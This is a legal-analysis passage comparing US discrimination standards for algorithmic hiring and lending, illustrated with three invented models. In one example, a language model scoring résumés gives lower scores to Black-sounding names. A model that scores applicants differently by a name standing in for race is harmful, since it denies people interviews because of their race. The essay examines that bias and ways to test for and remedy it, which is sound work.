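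A company can also discriminate intentionally by using a protected trait, even if it wishes nobody harm. A Los Angeles city department made female employees pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was accurate, but in 1978 the Supreme Court held that the department had violated Title VII by judging individual women by their sex. A lender that enters applicants' sex into a credit model does much the same thing, even if doing so makes the model more accurate.

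A third meaning is but-for causation, which exists when the decision would have been different without the trait. The Office of Legal Counsel reads "because of" in Title VII this way. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court said the test tells courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." A name-swap test does essentially the same thing. Strictly speaking, but-for causation does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Europe's counterpart to disparate treatment law, the law on direct discrimination, comes closer to this approach. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) notes that this law examines the "reasons or grounds" for a decision, so it could cover many algorithmic cases that the American intent requirement excludes.

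*Feeney* prevents courts from treating knowledge alone as a purpose to harm, so a company that knows about a disparity and does nothing has not, for that reason alone, discriminated intentionally, though some people would say it has. The Court said, however, that when harm to a group is inevitable, a judge can reasonably infer that lawmakers wanted it. The inference failed in *Feeney* because the history of the law pointed to a genuine wish to reward veterans. Knowledge counts for more in school harassment cases, where a school that receives federal funds can be liable for severe sexual harassment among students if it responds to known harassment with "deliberate indifference."

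Finally, a court can infer a discriminatory purpose when an employer turns down an alternative that works equally well and harms one group less. In 1975 the Supreme Court said that such an alternative would be evidence that the employer was using its test as a "pretext" for discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel would base disparate impact liability entirely on this kind of inference. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Feeney*, also wanted courts to consider the alternatives, along with how severe and foreseeable the harm was. He would have struck down the veterans' preference.

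### Three models, six standards

Three invented models show how much the choice of meaning matters.

An employer trains a model to screen résumés using data on its past hires. Its managers had often passed over people with gaps in their employment, so the model learned to give them low scores. Of the female applicants, 40% have a gap, often because they were caring for children, compared with 10% of the male applicants. The employer interviews 40% of applicants without a gap and 5% of applicants with one, regardless of sex. It therefore interviews 26% of the women and 36.5% of the men, an adverse impact ratio of 0.71.

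A second employer uses a **language model** to score résumés out of 100 and interviews everyone who scores at least 70. The same résumé typically scores 71 under a white-sounding name and 69 under a Black-sounding one. Nobody told the model to consider race. (The legal analysis would be the same if it favored Black names, as several recent models did.)

A lender trains a mortgage model. The training software makes random choices determined by a starting number called a seed. With the seed the lender happened to use, the model approves 60% of white applicants and 47% of Black applicants. Another seed would have produced an equally accurate model that approves 59% and 49%, respectively. The lender trained the model once and never compared approval rates.

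| Standard | Résumé screener | Language model | Mortgage model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose to harm | No | No | No |
| Use of the protected trait | No | Arguable | No |
| But-for causation | No | Yes, for applicants near the cutoff | No |
| Knowledge without repair | Only once the employer knows | Only once the employer knows | Only once the lender knows |
| Inference from a refused alternative | Only if the employer turned one down | Only if the employer turned one down | Only if the lender turned one down |
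| Outcome standard | Yes, unless the employer can justify the penalty for gaps | Only if it lowers a group's selection rate | Probably, because a fairer model is equally accurate |

None of the three companies wanted to hurt anyone, so all of them would pass a test of purpose. In the Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate*, Chiraag Bains calls laws against disparate treatment "inadequate" for AI because most systems are not deliberately designed to discriminate.

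The résumé screener penalizes men and women equally for gaps. It does not use applicants' sex, so changing only that would not change the score. The veterans' preference in *Feeney* worked the same way. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that it disadvantaged about 1.9 million men as well as about 3 million women, and took this as proof that the state had not meant to favor men. But the rejected women have a strong case under the outcome standard, because the penalty for gaps accounts for the entire disparity and the managers' past habits are not evidence that people with gaps do worse work.

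But-for causation fits the language model best. Some applicants would have received an interview under another name, and a name-swap test can prove it. It is harder to decide whether the model "uses" race. The employer never enters race, but Karvonen and Marks found good evidence that some models infer it from a résumé and respond to it. The employer could argue that names also signal age and social class, and that a pattern inside software doesn't mean the company decided to use race.

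This language model may pass the outcome standard. If the Black applicants have slightly stronger résumés than the white applicants, the two groups could receive interviews at the same rate even though every Black applicant loses two points. The applicants could try to challenge the use of names as a separate practice, but they would need to rerun the model without names to measure the effect of using them.

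The mortgage model's decision about an applicant might change with the seed, though not with the applicant's race. Two equally accurate models can make opposite predictions about the same person, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, so a rejected applicant may have been denied a mortgage by chance. The lender can justify using an accurate model, but it has no business reason to prefer this seed to the other. The outcome standard therefore fits well, provided the applicants can produce the second model. They can challenge only three of the 13 points, however, because the other ten remain with either seed.

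A model's legal status can change without any change to the model under the two meanings that depend on what the company knew or refused. The mortgage lender is not discriminating intentionally before anyone compares the seeds, but it might be if an analyst compares them and the lender ignores the result.

### Whose intent?

Intent standards assume that somebody made a decision for a reason. In a 2014 Jotwell review of early work on the subject, the law professor James Grimmelmann observed that when software finds a discriminatory pattern in data, it is hard to determine under Title VII who, if anyone, is culpable.

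The developer chose the language model's training text but has never seen this employer's applicants. The employer chose the model and wrote the prompt but cannot tell why a résumé scored 69. Each could truthfully deny any discriminatory purpose, although together they produced the result.

A court could instead look for the reason in the model. Employers can already be liable for bias that their decision-makers do not share. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that an employer could be liable when supervisors hostile to an employee's military service caused an unbiased executive to fire him. A model that lowers scores for Black names influences the decision much as those supervisors did. But the supervisors wanted the man fired, and a court would have to stretch the idea of motive far to find one in a model's settings.

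Lawmakers could avoid that debate by making whoever relies on a score responsible for what the model based it on, whether or not any person or model intended to discriminate. The employer with the language model would be liable under this rule. A name-swap test would be better evidence than the model's written explanations, which often omit the trait that changed the result. The rule would not help the mortgage applicants or the women rejected by the résumé screener, because their scores were not based on race or sex.

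### Can a company refuse what it never looked for?

Title VII makes an employer liable at step three if it "refuses to adopt" a less discriminatory alternative. To refuse something ordinarily means to turn down an offer. A federal appeals court in Chicago said in 2003 that workers must identify a workable alternative and give the employer an opportunity to adopt it. On that reading, an employer that never searches for a fairer model, and never hears of one, has not refused to adopt one.

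Plaintiffs have two ways around this. They can build the alternative during the lawsuit, so that an employer that keeps using the old model is refusing the alternative. This could protect future applicants, but it does less for the people the model has already rejected. Plaintiffs can also argue that the employer deliberately avoided learning the truth. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that a company has the required knowledge if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company that told its analysts never to compare results by sex might meet that test, but one that never thought of comparing them would not.

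The mortgage lender would find this defense harder to use. HUD's current rule, which the department has proposed to repeal, does not mention refusal. It requires only that another practice could serve the lender's interests with a less discriminatory effect.

The Office of Legal Counsel's approach depends heavily on refusal, yet the office acknowledges that employers often do not know of a disparity until they measure it. An employer could therefore avoid the inference of intent by not measuring.

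Even an actual refusal to switch is weak evidence of discriminatory purpose when the alternative is another model. An employer's motives look suspicious if it keeps a written test after seeing a practical exam that costs the same and predicts performance equally well. By contrast, a lender that declines to switch to a model trained with a different random seed is probably just avoiding the work or expense of checking and documenting it. A court would usually be wrong to infer that the lender wanted to harm Black borrowers, but without that inference, the court would leave an avoidable disparity in place.

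Intent standards still have advantages. They protect individuals even when their group does well overall, and they give a company little reason to adjust its results by race. These advantages are greatest when a model reacts to a signal of group membership, as the language model does.

### Does accuracy justify any disparity?

The outcome standard also has difficulty with trained models. The best-known account, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), describes this kind of discrimination as almost always an "unintentional emergent property" of an algorithm's use. Barocas and Selbst thought disparate impact law offered victims the best legal hope, but they doubted it would be enough.

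Barocas and Selbst's argument concerns step two, where the employer must justify its practice. Courts and the Uniform Guidelines accept a practice as a business necessity if its results predict job performance. Machine learning software searches for such correlations, so an employer with a trained model will usually have evidence that it predicts something. Barocas and Selbst concluded that Title VII "would appear to bless" the model, even if the correlation reflects past prejudice, unless applicants have a practical way to show that the correlation is spurious.

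The résumé screener would not pass so easily, because its accuracy measures only how well it predicts whom the managers hired. The objection becomes serious if the employer retrains the screener on a measure of performance, such as sales, and finds that people with gaps in their résumés sell slightly less. With records of 100,000 employees, a correlation of 0.01 would be statistically significant, although gaps would explain only one ten-thousandth of the variation in sales.

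*Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, a law review article, proposes that courts stop relying on fixed tests of statistical significance. They would instead consider whether the tool concerns the essential and important functions of the job and, under a flexible test of reasonableness, whether the correlation is large enough to matter. A correlation of 0.01 should be too small to pass.

*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, by Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, replies to Barocas and Selbst in the form of a court opinion from the fictional state of Zootopia. The court requires an employer whose model has a disparate impact to prove that the model predicts performance and to explain why. Under this rule, an employer could not defend a score that predicts performance only by reconstructing a protected trait. But an employer might also have to abandon an accurate model because nobody can explain it,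 and few people can fully explain a large language model's scores.

In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) states the test more simply as whether a screening device measures what the job requires. She cites a trucking company that turned away women because of a test it could not show was related to driving, although many of them had already done the work successfully. The EEOC obtained relief for them in 2021. That was an easy case because the company had no evidence that its test worked. A company that trained a model on its drivers' records would have some evidence, and the court would have to decide whether it was enough.

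Model multiplicity also weakens the objection, because applicants can still win at step three with an equally accurate model that does less harm. The mortgage applicants could win only this way. Even then, they would remove only the part of the disparity that such a model can avoid, so Barocas and Selbst's concern about the rest remains.

### Objections to counting outcomes

Even a perfect model can produce a disparity if one group has a larger share of qualified people. Critics can fairly object that the outcome standard makes companies answer for inequality they did not cause. Duke Power had not created North Carolina's unequal schools either, but the Supreme Court still required it to show that a diploma mattered for the job. An employer with a perfect model could meet that requirement and keep the model. Its burden would be producing the proof, which can still be considerable for a small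 employer.

People who disagree about that burden often disagree about the purpose of discrimination law, which evidence about how models behave cannot settle. Chien and colleagues describe two principles that compete in legal debates. Under anti-classification, treating people differently because of a protected trait is wrong, whichever group benefits. Under anti-subordination, the law should work to dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that requires considering which group people belong to. Someone who accepts only the first principle will see little reason to investigate the résumé screener, since it treats men and women with the same résumé alike.

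Another objection is that fairness measures conflict, so companies cannot obey a standard nobody has defined. Courts have largely avoided this problem by starting with selection rates and considering other evidence when the employer justifies its practice. They have not settled how large a gap in selection rates must be to require justification, or how much accuracy an alternative may lose, so a company knows what to measure but not always what result is good enough.

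The outcome standard also requires outcomes that can be counted. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) explains that disparate impact law could apply to a language model that directly chooses which applicants to interview. Many other uses of generative AI do not allocate jobs, homes or loans, so existing discrimination law may not apply to them, even when, for example, a chatbot gives one group worse career advice.

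Plaintiffs must also prove that the model caused the disparity. Alice Xiang points out in *Algorithmic Bias* (2021) that *Inclusive Communities* required a causal connection between a decision-making process and unequal outcomes, whereas researchers often measure a disparity without identifying its cause. Causation is simple to show for the résumé screener, because men and women would receive interviews at the same rate without the penalty for résumé gaps. But in a model with thousands of interacting inputs, two experts could trace the same disparity to different inputs. Title VII eases this problem by letting plaintiffs challenge the whole process as one practice when nobody can separate its parts.

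Xiang suggests that causal inference could bring fairness techniques closer to the law. Developers would use data on protected traits to counteract causal links between race and the other data. That might work better than deleting race, but it carries the legal risk of any method that uses group membership to shape a model's scores.

Responsibility is hard to divide because the developer and the deployer control different things. The developer can retrain the model but may lack data on real applicants, while the deployer has that data but usually cannot retrain the model. Each may wait for the other to act. It makes sense to hold each responsible for what it controls. The developer of the language model could have found the effect of names before selling the model, while the employer chose the cutoff of 70 and could have removed the names. The ruling in Mobley's case that a vendor can be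 an employer's agent would allow claims against both.

### A duty to take reasonable care

Under a negligence standard, a company is liable if it fails to take reasonable care to prevent harm. Title VII already applies this standard to harassment by coworkers. An employer is liable if it knew or should have known about the harassment and did not respond properly. In *Negligent Discrimination* (1993), the law professor David Oppenheimer argued for applying the standard to other discrimination that employers could have prevented. Colorado's 2024 AI law included a duty of reasonable care, but the state repealed it before it took effect.

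Judges sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution when:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

For the lender in the earlier example, testing and repair cost $0.2 million, and the model had a 30% chance of an unjustified disparity. Suppose such a disparity would deny loans to 500 people and cost each of them $3,000. The expected harm is then $0.45 million (0.3 × 500 × $3,000), which is more than the cost of testing and repair, so a lender that does not test is negligent. Weaker enforcement reduced what the lender might have to pay, which was all its own calculation counted, but it does not reduce the applicants' losses, which the negligence formula counts.

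A negligence standard also covers companies that refuse to look for disparities, because not looking can itself be careless. All three hypothetical companies could have found their disparities cheaply. The first employer could have counted interviews by sex, the second could have swapped names on a few hundred résumés, and the lender could have retrained its model with different random seeds.

The main weakness is vagueness. Companies would probably defend themselves by showing that they tested as much as their competitors did, which would not be reassuring if none of them tested much. Courts do not have to accept that defense. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, although most of the industry did not supply them.

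A negligence rule adds a requirement of fault to the outcome standard, but a court still has to decide which disparities count as harm. An employer that searched carefully and was still left with a disparity would not be liable, and applicants harmed by that disparity would have no remedy. This should reduce the pressure to hire by quota.

To show reasonable care, a developer would measure the harms it could foresee. It would compare selection rates at the cutoffs its customers are likely to use, run name-swap tests with realistic prompts, and compare retrained versions of the model. It would also record why it stopped searching.

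### Testing without liability for the results

Lawmakers could require companies to test their models without penalizing them for what they find. New York City's audit law does this, and the EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for developers. A company would have no legal reason to adjust its results by race, and applicants and regulators would get information they now struggle to obtain.

The developer would measure whatever the law specifies, so the problems it finds would depend on which tests the law requires. An audit like New York's, applied to all three models, would report a ratio of 0.71 for the résumé screener and 0.78 for the mortgage model. It could miss the effect of names on the language model, and it would not show that retraining the mortgage model with another seed gives a smaller gap. A law that also required a name-swap test and a comparison of several retrained models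 would cover all three problems.

Required testing would also make an intent standard more workable. A company that has to test can no longer avoid learning about a disparity by not looking. If the test includes a search for alternatives, the company will have to accept or reject a specific fairer model, and a court can examine its reasons. But the company would then have reason to fear its own test results, even if the testing law attached no penalty to them. The city's experience suggests that a testing law also needs active enforcement.

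### Unfairness to consumers

Consumer protection law offers a standard that requires neither intent nor a protected group. In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis and colleagues compare disparate impact with the ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. They focus on the unfairness test, which weighs an injury consumers cannot avoid against the practice's benefits.

The mortgage applicants could easily show that they could not avoid the injury. They cannot change their race or see how a lender's model works, so they have no practical way to avoid the disparity by shopping around. It is less certain that the injury is "substantial," as the law requires. In one illustration, Gillis and colleagues assume that a gap of 10 percentage points triggers disparate impact law but that a finding of unfairness requires 15. The mortgage model, with its gap of 13 points, would then violate only disparate impact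 law. They add that a small disparity could violate only the unfairness standard, because a gap too small to be practically significant under disparate impact law might still seriously injure a few people.

The two standards also differ on which alternatives a company must accept, since the unfairness standard allows a larger loss of accuracy if the disparity shrinks enough. In the researchers' tests on German credit data, some models nearly eliminated the gap between men and women but lost 4.5 points of accuracy. The unfairness standard could justify that loss, but the disparate impact cutoffs they tested allowed at most two points. On US census data, one model narrowed the gap by 0.75 points and lost less than a point of accuracy. It met the more lenient disparate impact cutoffs but none of the unfairness rules.

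These results depend on treating the gap between groups as the injury. The law's wording does not require that reading, and another could reverse the conclusion about the mortgage model. Suppose 4,000 white people and 1,000 Black people apply. With the second seed, the model would approve 20 more Black applicants and 40 fewer white applicants than with the first. A regulator who counted the total number of injured consumers would prefer the first seed, although it has the larger disparity. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would have to decide how to weigh disparities against accuracy.

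A developer working under this standard would measure accuracy, the gap between groups, and the harm each rejected person suffers. It would then compare alternatives by how much the gap shrinks for each point of accuracy lost.

The standard would probably do little for the applicants whom the résumé screener and the language model rejected, because they were seeking jobs, not buying anything. It also has few federal enforcers left. The FTC first challenged discrimination as an unfair practice in its 2022 case against the car dealer Passport, over the objection of a commissioner who argued that the FTC Act is not an antidiscrimination law. The agency has since adopted that commissioner's view.

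States can still use the idea. All states have laws against unfair or deceptive practices, and consumers can generally sue under these laws. But Gillis and colleagues report that seven states exempt most lenders and 21 exempt insurance companies. State attorneys general can also enforce the federal ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance.

The bans on deception and abuse could cover some harms that don't involve approving or rejecting anyone. Gillis and colleagues give the example of a language model that systematically gives more misleading information to members of a protected group. If a mortgage company's chatbot misstated repayment terms more often to one group of customers, a comparison of approval rates would not reveal it. The developer would have to compare the chatbot's error rates by group.
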